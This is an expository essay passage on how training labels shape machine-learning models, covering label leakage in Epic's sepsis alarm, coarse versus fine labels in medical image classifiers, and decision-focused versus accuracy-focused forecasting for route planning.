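Epic developed version 1 with data from three health systems. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score, here from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic labelled stays as sepsis if hospitals had billed them as sepsis, and placed the onset at the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering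 antibiotics or laboratory work. In Singh's view, this amounts to predicting the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. The NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, also describes Epic's definition as based on treatment and care.

The Epic sepsis model's inputs also included clinicians' actions. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists medications and procedures alongside vital signs and laboratory results, and one of its authors worked at Epic. Epic said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the model has 50 variables, including medication orders. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) specifies that antibiotics were one of the predictors.

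Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis in a feverish, confused patient, orders a blood culture to test for bacteria, and prescribes antibiotics. The prescription changes one of the model's inputs, so the score rises when the software next calculates it, within 20 minutes. In the training data, such prescriptions were often followed by a bill for sepsis, and some were used to define when sepsis began, so a model trained on those data will tend to give them a large weight. The alarm may then go off because the doctor already suspects sepsis, so it gives the doctor no new information.

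Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspects some of the data encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally. Antibiotics are a real sign that sepsis is more likely, whereas the remote patient's distance from the hospital pushed the prediction the wrong way. A program that sorts old records should probably use antibiotics, but they come too late to be a good basis for an early warning.

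### Accuracy before the first order

Evaluations of the alarm mostly report the AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots the share of sepsis patients the model catches against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, at every cutoff. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. If two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three others score 7, 3 and 2, the patient with sepsis scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so a high AUC doesn't mean that the scores are probabilities a hospital could use in the threshold rule.

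Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model. Singh's team tested it on close to 40,000 hospital stays and got 0.63, using a clinical definition of sepsis and excluding alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled figure of 0.65 from three studies. Singh thinks Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its timing differently, not that Epic's analysis was wrong. Bennett and colleagues, who graded the model against billing codes, found an AUC of 0.73. But the score typically reached their cutoff 7 hours after staff had first drawn blood to measure lactate, which doctors check when they suspect sepsis.

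Kamran and colleagues separated the model's accuracy from the advantage it gained when clinicians had already begun responding to sepsis. They calculated results for three periods, using 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, by the criteria of two federal agencies. The last two columns use the hospital's alarm cutoff.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
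|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The "first sign of treatment" means the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement. In 84.8% of the hospital stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. In the last row, a patient flagged by the alarm was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the study.

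Part of the decline occurs because less information is available early in a stay, not because of leakage. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. The researchers therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the criteria to 0.51 for those made before treatment, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The Epic model's extra decline of 0.06 is a better, though still rough, guide to how much it relied on orders than its whole decline of 0.15.

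Version 1 also gave little warning in the emergency departments of two county hospitals in Houston. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, analysed 145,885 visits and found a median lead time of 0 minutes. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the onset. Some of the delay may have occurred because the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart. Staff could also see the alerts, which may have led them to order cultures and antibiotics sooner, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis.

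An alarm that mostly repeats one clinician's suspicion could still be useful if it reaches a colleague who hasn't noticed. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reports that when staff could see Epic's warnings, emergency patients got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. Epic answered Kamran and colleagues by pointing to published benefits at hospitals with different workflows, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Such results are better evidence of version 1's effect on patients than an AUC is, but they don't show that it could detect sepsis before doctors did.

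### A disease defined partly by its treatment

For version 2, released in 2022, Epic adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. This definition, known as Sepsis-3, looks like a property label because it requires an infection and resulting organ failure, whatever anyone does about them. Software can estimate organ failure from measurements such as blood tests. Infection is harder to identify because hospital records don't reliably show when a doctor first suspected one.

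Researchers therefore infer the suspicion from what the doctor ordered. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, count an infection as suspected if staff ordered a culture of a body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, the first within a set period around the order. In practice, then,

recorded sepsis = organ dysfunction + culture + antibiotics

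with all three close together in time. The first item is a property of the patient and the other two are actions.

*A Machine Learning Sepsis Prediction Algorithm for Intended Intensive Care Unit Use* dates the suspicion of infection from the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first. Suppose three patients have the same infection, and their organs begin to fail at noon. One doctor orders a culture and antibiotics at 10 a.m., and another does so at 6 p.m. The third overlooks the infection, and the patient happens to recover. Under this rule, infection was suspected from 10 a.m. in the first patient, from 6 p.m. in the second, and never in the third. An evaluation would therefore count a noon alarm for the third patient as false, even though a hospital would want an alarm for just this sort of patient.

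The recorded onset is also a poor guide to when treatment should start. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset, so a model that predicted the onset perfectly, but only two hours ahead, would have alerted them too late.

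### How much better is version 2?

Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had adjusted version 2 to its own past patients. Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2's AUC fell by no more than 0.03. Correct alarms came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

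This is much better evidence of early warning than anything published about version 1's accuracy. But it still covers only patients whom clinicians eventually tested and treated, because nobody else could meet the definition. The study also left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. They made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. False alarms remained common. At a cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

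*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy of version 2 on 198,494 hospital visits and graded the same scores against three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | What sets the time of onset | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | Culture or antibiotics | 2.9% | 0.89 |
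| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 2.0% | 0.85 |

Version 2 was trained on Sepsis-3 labels, but it ranked patients most accurately when judged by SEP-1, whose onset in this study didn't depend on an order. This is evidence against the idea that version 2 merely predicts what doctors will order. At any given cutoff, however, a larger share of its alarms were correct under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients meet that definition.

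Dutta and colleagues also restricted the scores to the period before treatment. For Sepsis-3, leaving out everything after the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics didn't lower the AUC. This is weak reassurance, because a culture or antibiotics already set the onset that the main analysis tried to predict in advance. Lactate is a more independent test because it isn't part of the definition. Restricting the scores to the time before the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. That restriction may also have changed the mix of patients, though, since the share of alarms that were correct went up. Version 2 still uses medications and procedures as inputs, so some leakage remains possible.

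The result also depends on the unit of analysis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated version 2's AUC in two ways from the same 31,951 hospital stays and got 0.86 and 0.62.

The higher figure comes from giving each patient a single score. For a patient who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score from the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, they took the highest score from the whole stay. Clinicians at the bedside could not choose scores this way, because they don't know whether or when sepsis will begin. The method also discards false alarms from earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis.

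For the lower figure, the researchers went through each stay hour by hour, beginning two hours after admission. Each time, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. This is closer to what a clinician needs to know when an alarm goes off. The number of false alarms for each correct one rose from about 6 to 24. Hospitals often silence repeated alarms, and when the researchers did so for eight hours at a time, the AUC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms were blocking later correct alarms.

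Version 2 has had AUCs higher than 0.62 elsewhere. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they scored individual predictions over the next 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over 8 hours. Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's general version, without local adjustment. They also compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so a model couldn't score higher just by using the fact that most sepsis begins soon after admission.

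### Budgets, workload and benefit

For some decisions, spending or treatment is itself the right thing to predict. An insurer setting aside money for next year needs to know what its patients will cost, including the effects of unequal access. In the invented example, the insurer should budget $6,000 for the patient in group B, who needs $10,000 of care but will cost $6,000. A hospital pharmacy has to stock the antibiotics that doctors will order, whether or not every order is justified.

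Enrolling an expensive patient in the care-management programme saves money only if the extra help lowers that patient's costs. So even if the programme is also meant to save money, that doesn't justify having the algorithm look for expensive patients. The health system needs to know how much enrolment would change a patient's costs or health, which neither predicted spending nor a count of chronic conditions measures. To estimate this, it would have to compare similar patients inside and outside the programme, ideally after assigning places at random.

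Even a budget forecast can fail when the institution changes. If a new clinic gave group B the same access as group A, the patient who cost $6,000 would cost $9,000 without being any sicker. An insurer that had recorded need and access separately could update its forecast by changing the number for group B's access, while one that had recorded only spending would have to wait for new bills. Sepsis labels can also shift. Kamran and colleagues point out that US quality measures encourage hospitals to treat sepsis early. If doctors respond by ordering cultures and antibiotics sooner, the recorded onset can move earlier even though the disease develops as before.

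## Fine categories, coarse categories and referral decisions in image classifiers

An action label can be correct and still omit most of what an image shows, because many different things call for the same response. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam et al., 2018) describes a system that sorts patients by urgency at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. There, geographic atrophy, in which patches of the retina waste away, and central serous retinopathy, in which fluid collects under the retina, both lead to a routine referral, so a network trained only on referrals gets the same label for both.

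### What a shared label leaves unrewarded

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far a network's answers are from the labels. In classification it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Suppose a scan shows geographic atrophy, and a network gives that condition a probability of 0.5, central serous retinopathy 0.3, and conditions with other referrals 0.2. Its probability for "routine" is then 0.8, so with a referral label the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. With a label that names the condition, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) show that the loss always splits in this way:

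fine loss = coarse loss + within-class loss

Here the within-class loss is −ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.47, and it measures confusion between conditions that share a referral. If the network swapped the 0.5 and the 0.3, the coarse loss would stay at 0.22, so training on referrals wouldn't correct the mistake.

The network may still represent the two conditions differently. They look different, so it may need different features (internal measurements of the image) to recognise each as routine, and the coarse loss doesn't reward merging those features either.

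*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of which features a network fails to learn from coarse labels. Most photographs of cats and dogs show the ears, so a network trained only to tell cats from dogs can learn ear shapes and get nearly every training picture right. The loss is then close to zero, which leaves little to drive further learning. If "dog" covers 50 equally common breeds, a feature peculiar to one breed appears in about a fiftieth as many pictures as the ears do, and in the theory the network's response to it grows about 50 times more slowly. With breed labels, the ears and the breed's own feature are equally common within each class, so the network learns both. This helps it classify hard pictures, such as a close-up of fur with no ears in view. Hong and colleagues prove this for a simple two-layer network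 trained only on easy pictures, a setting that they say exaggerates the effect.

### ImageNet at six levels of detail

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ImageNet-21k, a large photo collection whose categories form a hierarchy, so that a poodle is also a dog and an animal. They pretrained a vision transformer, a common type of image network, with labels from one level of the hierarchy, then trained it further on ImageNet-1k, a standard set with 1,000 categories, and measured its accuracy there. An earlier version of the study, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023), gives the results.

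| Categories in pretraining | Accuracy on the 1,000 categories |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% |
| 519 | 77.53% |
| 160 | 75.53% |
| 38 | 72.75% |

A network trained only on ImageNet-1k scored 77.91%. Pretraining on a much larger collection therefore brought no benefit with 519 categories, and with 38 the score was about 5 points lower. The 77.91% comes from another team's paper, so differences in training may explain part of that gap, but not the steady decline down the table.

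The bottom three rows resemble what happens when someone reuses coarse labels for a finer decision. The network first learned to treat many things alike, and further training with finer labels didn't fully make up for that start. The resemblance is only partial, because every label in the experiment names what a picture shows rather than a response to it.

### When finer labels stop helping

In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues always gave the network the same final task, which was to sort photographs of living things into 11 broad groups. They varied the pretraining labels but kept the pictures the same. Errors fell as the number of pretraining categories rose towards about 1,000, then increased again. When each category has only a few pictures, a network can separate the categories by trivial details that don't help with the final task. The categories also had to be meaningful, and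 randomly assigned ones gave the worst results. Categories that a clustering program found within each of the 11 groups worked better than those it found across the whole collection, which could mix pictures from different groups.

Pirovano and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on how the categories are grouped. They trained small networks to sort pictures into two groups, using either the group labels or the finer category labels. When the groups were animals and vehicles, the finer labels never helped, since a network can distinguish a paw from a wheel without distinguishing cats from dogs. When one group contained cats and trucks and the other dogs and cars, the finer labels helped consistently, because the network had to separate cats from dogs anyway.

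Action labels often produce groups of the second kind. For example, "urgent" covers every condition that can't wait, and those conditions need not look alike. If the result carries over, finer labels should be especially useful for training a network to choose actions, even if the hospital only wants the action. The experiments didn't test this, and they used much simpler networks than current ones.

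For groupings between these extremes, finer labels helped when there were few training examples and hurt when there were many. The benefit with few examples only appears to contradict Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem when data are limited, because a finer label also adds information about each example. With few examples, that information helped more than the extra difficulty hurt. With many, the small networks seemed to use capacity on distinctions that were unnecessary for the final question. The pattern partly reversed in AlexNet, a larger network with far more adjustable numbers than training pictures.

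Labels at an intermediate level of detail also did best in Wang, Mahajan and Ramanathan (2020), *What leads to generalization of object proposals?*. They trained a detector to draw boxes around objects, using the same pictures and boxes each time but different labels, and then tested it on 50 kinds of object absent from the training labels. With a single label, "object", the detector's average recall over its best 100 boxes was 61.7%. It rose to 63.4% with 86 labels and 65.2% with 398, then fell to 64.2% with 432. Most of these gains are small, and Wang and colleagues suggest that 86 labels may be the best value because they cost much less to collect.

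A newer result suggests that coarse labels do not always impoverish a network. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet pictures sorted into between 2 and 64 broad classes. In networks trained on only eight classes, the internal similarities between pictures followed activity in the visual cortex of people and monkeys at least as closely as in networks trained on 1,000 classes. The eight-class networks also agreed better with people about which of three objects was the odd one out. Most of the broad classes came from features of an already trained network, which might have passed on some of its knowledge, but eight handmade classes based on distinctions such as natural or artificial gave similar results.

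Mehta and Bonner also checked whether the coarse network was just a trimmed version of the fine one. Keeping only the main dimensions of the 1,000-class network didn't reproduce the effect, so training on coarse labels had reorganised the features. Their results are compatible with Hong and colleagues' because the two studies used different tests. A network can match people's judgement that a gorilla is more like a rabbit than an engine and still be bad at telling breeds apart. Mehta and Bonner say that recognising breeds needs further learning.

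### An eye scan in two steps

De Fauw and colleagues divided the referral task between two networks. The first takes an OCT scan, a three-dimensional image of the retina made with infrared light, and assigns each point to one of 15 classes, which include healthy tissues, signs of disease and imaging faults. They trained it on 877 scans, after specialists had outlined the tissues on about three of the 128 slices in each scan. The second network takes only the resulting map and gives probabilities for four levels of referral (urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only) and for ten further diagnoses. They trained it on the maps of 14,884 scans, with labels based on specialists' readings and patients' records. The first network was therefore trained on property labels, and the second on both property and action labels.

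The system chose the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 new patients, judged by what their later records showed they had needed. Using the scan alone, the two best of eight experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% of the patients, and the other six did significantly worse than the system. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and clinical notes, five of them came close to the system's performance. The system never recommended observation only for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

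The researchers also trained a single network to predict the referral directly from the raw scan. Its error rate was also 5.5%, so using the tissue map neither helped nor hurt accuracy on the original scanner.

They then tested the system on scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's machine. Its error rate rose to 46.6%, because the first network mistook the sharper image for extra layers of retina. Specialists outlined tissues on 152 scans from the new machine, and the researchers retrained the first network on these and the old ones. They did not change the second network or collect new referral labels. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 patients out of 116, which is too few to show that the system did better than on the old scanner. In a smaller trial with 61 scans from a third machine, retraining with just six outlined scans cut the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

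This is good evidence that what the second network learned can still apply when the scanner changes. It is weaker evidence that the two-step design is necessary, because the comparison with the single network covered only the original scanner. The single network might also have adapted after some training on scans from the new one, although those scans would have needed referral labels.

### If the referral rules changed

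The scanner experiment changed the input and left the decision as it was. De Fauw and colleagues came closest to changing the decision when they varied the cost of mistakes. They gave each kind of wrong referral a number of penalty points, up to 100 for leaving a patient who needs urgent treatment under observation, and rescaled the four referral probabilities to reduce the total. This lowered the average penalty without retraining either network. They used a similar adjustment for yes-or-no diagnoses, replacing an output q with

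p = aq / (aq + (1 − a)(1 − q))

If a is 0.8, an output of 0.3 becomes about 0.63. The adjustment is a way of moving the threshold, since keeping it at 0.5 has the same effect as lowering it to 0.2 on the original scale.

Rescaling can't change the referral level of just one condition, though. Suppose a new drug makes it important to treat geographic atrophy quickly, and the hospital changes its referral from routine to urgent. Raising the probability of "urgent" for every routine case would also move central serous retinopathy to urgent. But the second network also gives a separate probability for geographic atrophy, so the hospital could write a new rule based on it without retraining. It could also use the recorded diagnoses to relabel the old scans, then retrain only the second network.

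The single network could also learn from the relabelled scans, so for this kind of change the record of diagnoses is more useful than the tissue map. The map would help with a rule based on something it shows directly, such as the volume of fluid under the retina, which software can calculate from the outlines.

Some referral rules would need information that the system doesn't provide. The referral pathway covers 53 key diagnoses, many more than the system reports separately. The map allows only one tissue label per point, and De Fauw and colleagues suggest that other uses might need extra channels, for example to record inflammation. A rule that depended on the patient's eyesight would need information from outside the scan. The researchers chose their table of diagnoses and referrals to suit Moorfields and expect the design to work with other tables, but they left trials in other settings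 to future work.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

A property label can be true but too coarse for the decision. In a pneumothorax, air escapes into the space around a lung, and the lung partly or completely collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. The lung may still be partly collapsed on the next X-ray, so "pneumothorax" can be a correct label before and after treatment.

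*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, and then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was visible. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

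The overall figure looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain. In an invented example with the same proportions, a network detects 90% of 800 drained cases and 50% of 200 undrained ones. It detects 82% of all cases, but 720 of those 820 detections are patients who already have a drain, so they do little to help a hospital decide who needs one. The network misses 100 of the undrained patients, the group that most needs an alarm. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that an untreated collapsed lung (pneumothorax) can threaten life, while a treated one is usually benign.

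As with the sepsis alarm, the network can pick up a sign of what doctors have already done. But here the label is right. It leaves out whether the patient has been treated, which the decision also depends on. Better accuracy on "pneumothorax" wouldn't necessarily fix this, because a network could improve by recognising drains more reliably.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such unlabelled groups within a class hidden stratification. It can have causes other than a drain. A hip-fracture network found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", the AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. The researchers suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter to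 them. If so, "abnormal" partly records what a doctor thought worth reporting, which brings it closer to an action label.

One of their methods for finding hidden groups also shows that a network can still partly separate groups that share a label. They applied a clustering program to the chest network's internal features for the collapsed lungs. In the cluster with the most errors, 17% of images had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with the fewest, so the network had kept treated and untreated patients partly separate. The method failed on the bone and joint X-rays, where the clusters contained similar shares of hardware and of degenerative disease.

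### Newer medical models

Later research has confirmed that the drain matters. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined why classifiers detect collapsed lungs less well in one sex than in the other. The difference was significant with the natural mix of drains, but not after the researchers balanced the test data by drain. An audit that compared only men and women would have missed the cause of the gap.

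Checking for such groups still takes a lot of work because many collections don't record them. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a separate classifier to find drains in the CheXpert collection and discard the images that classifier was unsure about. Some differences never enter a patient's record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that audits based on recorded attributes can't find failures that come from characteristics of the image signal.

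Finer disease labels don't prevent shortcuts either. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* compared several models on seven classes of retinal photograph. An audit found that image width alone separated diabetic retinopathy from the other six classes in 11,221 of 11,223 images, because the diabetic retinopathy images came from a different source. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that networks missed more abnormalities when the image showed architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue. This held even after accounting for breast density, race and age.

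Models that answer questions about images can miss every case of a particular diagnosis. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five open models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, covering seven findings equally. MedGemma had the best overall accuracy, at 69.8%, against 62.0% for Lingshu. But MedGemma found only 38% of the 432 collapsed lungs, while Lingshu found 67%. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL found none and explained their wrong answers in fluent medical language. These models are small, and the leading systems of 2026 may not share the fault, although a version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger still found only 4%.

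Kale and Bajwa repeated the test on SIIM-ACR, a collection in which radiologists have outlined each collapsed lung. Lingshu found 86% of the collapsed lungs and MedGemma 47%, while HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL again found none of 432. SIIM-ACR also includes patients with drains, so the 86% may overstate how well Lingshu would do on untreated patients. Kale and Bajwa think the outlines remove this worry, but an outline confirms that the lung is collapsed, not that the patient has no drain.

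The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of the two models that had found nothing. The probe could detect collapsed lungs, so the models had kept some of the relevant information but didn't use it in their answers. Kale and Bajwa attribute the failure partly to weaker features and partly to how the models turned features into answers. An engineer who saw only the answers might conclude that the models needed to learn a new feature, when retraining how they use their existing features could correct some of the fault.

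## Training for accurate forecasts or for good decisions

The same recorded property can serve as the label for training a model to make either accurate forecasts or forecasts that lead to good decisions, depending on how training scores mistakes. The choice matters when the forecasts go to an optimiser, a program that searches the possible decisions for the best one. For instance, a delivery company might forecast the travel time on every road each morning and pass the forecasts to a route planner.

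The usual approach has two stages. The company trains the forecaster to keep its errors small, normally by minimising the average squared difference between forecast and recorded times. The optimiser then treats the forecasts as if they were true. In decision-focused learning, the company trains the forecaster to minimise the regret of the route that the optimiser picks. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define this regret as

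regret = c·w\*(ĉ) − c·w\*(c)

Here c lists the true times of all the roads and ĉ lists the forecasts. A route w is a list with a 1 for each road it uses and a 0 for every other road, so c·w is the route's true time. The route w\*(ĉ) is fastest according to the forecasts, and w\*(c) is the route that is actually fastest.

Both approaches learn from the same records, which pair features such as the weather and the hour with the travel times that followed. Neither needs recorded routes, so both use property labels. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) describes a separate line of work that trains networks to output the decision itself. A decision-focused forecaster still outputs a number for each road, and a planner can use those numbers in a new problem. The numbers may be poor estimates of minutes, though. Doubling every forecast leaves the fastest route and the regret unchanged,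 so training on regret alone doesn't even determine the scale.

### A worse fit and a better route

Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate the difference with two roads whose costs depend on one feature. The costs follow curves, but the forecaster can only draw a straight line for each road. Lines that minimise squared error stay close to the 20 recorded cases but cross in the wrong place, so the planner takes the wrong road for a range of feature values. Lines that minimise regret fit the data poorly, but they cross where the true costs do and lead to no wrong choices in the training data.

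In Liu's version, one route always costs 1 and the cost of the other depends on a feature that runs from 0 to 8. The best choice switches when the feature is about 1, but the least-squares line puts the switch at 4. Liu concludes that a company should collect its data mostly between 0 and 2, where the two costs are close. This is good advice as long as the fixed-cost route costs 1. If a toll raised that cost, the switch would move to a part of the range where the company had few records and the decision-focused line fitted badly.

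The same pattern appears in neural networks. In *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (2018), the two-stage networks were nearly always significantly more accurate than the decision-focused ones but led to worse decisions. On a budget allocation task, the decision-focused networks led to the best decisions of all the methods but had the largest squared errors. On a synthetic version of that task, one decision-focused network's forecasts looked completely unlike the true values.

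### How SPO+ treats a small road network

Regret is hard to train on directly. A small change in a forecast usually leaves the route as it was, so the regret stays the same and gives no hint about which way to adjust. Then the route switches and the regret jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute called SPO+, which changes without jumps and is never smaller than the regret. Their formula is equivalent to

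SPO+ = (2ĉ − c)·w\*(c) − the minimum over all routes w of (2ĉ − c)·w

The times 2ĉ − c are the true times with every forecast error doubled, since 2ĉ − c equals c + 2(ĉ − c). SPO+ measures how much slower the truly fastest route is, at these distorted times, than the route that is fastest at them. Doubling the errors adds a safety margin, because a forecast that only just picks the right route still has a positive loss.

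In an invented road network, every trip crosses a bridge and then follows a valley road, a hill road or a forest road. The last two columns show how each kind of training would change the forecast.

| Road | True minutes | Forecast | With error doubled | SPO+ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 5 | 9 | 13 | no change | lower |
| Valley | 10 | 13 | 16 | lower | lower |
| Hill | 12 | 11 | 10 | raise | raise |
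| Forest | 30 | 24 | 18 | no change | raise |

The fastest trip uses the valley road and takes 15 minutes. The hill road has the shorter forecast time, but that trip actually takes 17 minutes, so the regret is 2 minutes. With the forecast errors doubled, the valley trip would take 29 minutes and the hill trip 23, so the SPO+ loss is the difference, 6 minutes.

SPO+ training compares those two trips. It lowers the forecasts for roads that only the truly fastest trip uses and raises those for roads that only the other trip uses. The bridge is on both trips and the forest road is on neither, so their forecasts don't change, even though they have the two largest errors. Training on this case stops once the valley forecast is one minute below the hill forecast, which is half the true gap. Squared-error training would keep correcting the forecasts for all four roads, with the largest initial correction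 on the forest road.

The neglected errors do no harm until the options change. Suppose floods close the valley and hill roads, and a ferry that always takes 27 minutes replaces them. The planner chooses the forest road because its forecast is 24 minutes, but the road actually takes 30, three minutes longer than the ferry.

A single case exaggerates the problem, because on other mornings the forest road may be on one of the two trips that SPO+ compares. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that with unlimited data and a model that can represent any pattern, minimising SPO+ gives the true average cost of every road. They assume that one route is best at the average costs, and that recorded costs vary symmetrically around their averages and can take any value. Every road then has some chance of being on the best route. Least-squares training gives the same averages under these conditions. In practice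 the two methods differ because models and data are limited and some roads are almost never worth taking.

### Moving the start and the destination

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, tested forecasters on problems that changed after training. One test used a 5×5 grid of junctions joined by 40 one-way roads. During training, all roads ran right or down, and each trip went from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. The cost of each road came from the formula

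cost = ((s + 3) / 3.5)^degree + 1

where s is the sum of a random selection of five features, divided by √5. The forecaster was linear. At degree 2, a straight line is close to the true relationship, and at degree 8 it is badly wrong. Each run had 1,000 training cases and 500 test cases, and the results are averages over five runs. Regret is a percentage of the total cost of the best routes.

For the changed problem, Lee and colleagues kept the trained forecasters but moved the start to the bottom-left corner and the destination to the top-right. The vertical roads ran up instead of down. They kept the same junctions and generated costs in the same way.

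| Training method | Degree 2, original corners | Degree 2, new corners | Degree 8, original corners | Degree 8, new corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.14% | 0.14% | 15.4% | 14.0% |
| SPO+ | 0.12% | 9.38% | 4.4% | 43.4% |
| LAVA | 0.10% | 16.84% | 6.2% | 123.4% |
| PEAR | 0.10% | 0.32% | 4.2% | 21.4% |

LAVA is a decision-focused method that uses a precomputed list of the solutions next to the best one. PEAR is Lee and colleagues' own method.

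At degree 2, squared error and SPO+ initially differed by less than the variation between runs. Moving the corners multiplied SPO+'s regret by nearly 80 and left squared error's unchanged. At degree 8, SPO+ had a real advantage before the move, with less than a third of squared error's regret, but had three times as much afterward. LAVA's routes then cost more than twice as much as the best ones.

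The layout of the grid helps explain this. Only one of the 70 possible routes between the original corners passes through the bottom-left corner, so accurate forecasts for the two roads that meet there would have done little to reduce the SPO+ loss. After the change, every trip had to begin on one of those two roads. The linear forecaster also had separate weights for each road, so learning the costs of roads in the middle of the grid didn't improve its forecasts for the edge.

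Reversing the vertical roads can also make a harmless error harmful. Suppose the forecasts are 2 too high for both roads into a junction and 2 too low for both roads out of it. Every route through the junction uses one road of each kind, so the errors cancel and regret-based training doesn't penalize them. Once the vertical roads are reversed, a route can arrive from the left and leave upwards, along two roads that both used to lead into the junction. If the roads keep their old forecasts, the forecast total for this route is 4 too high.

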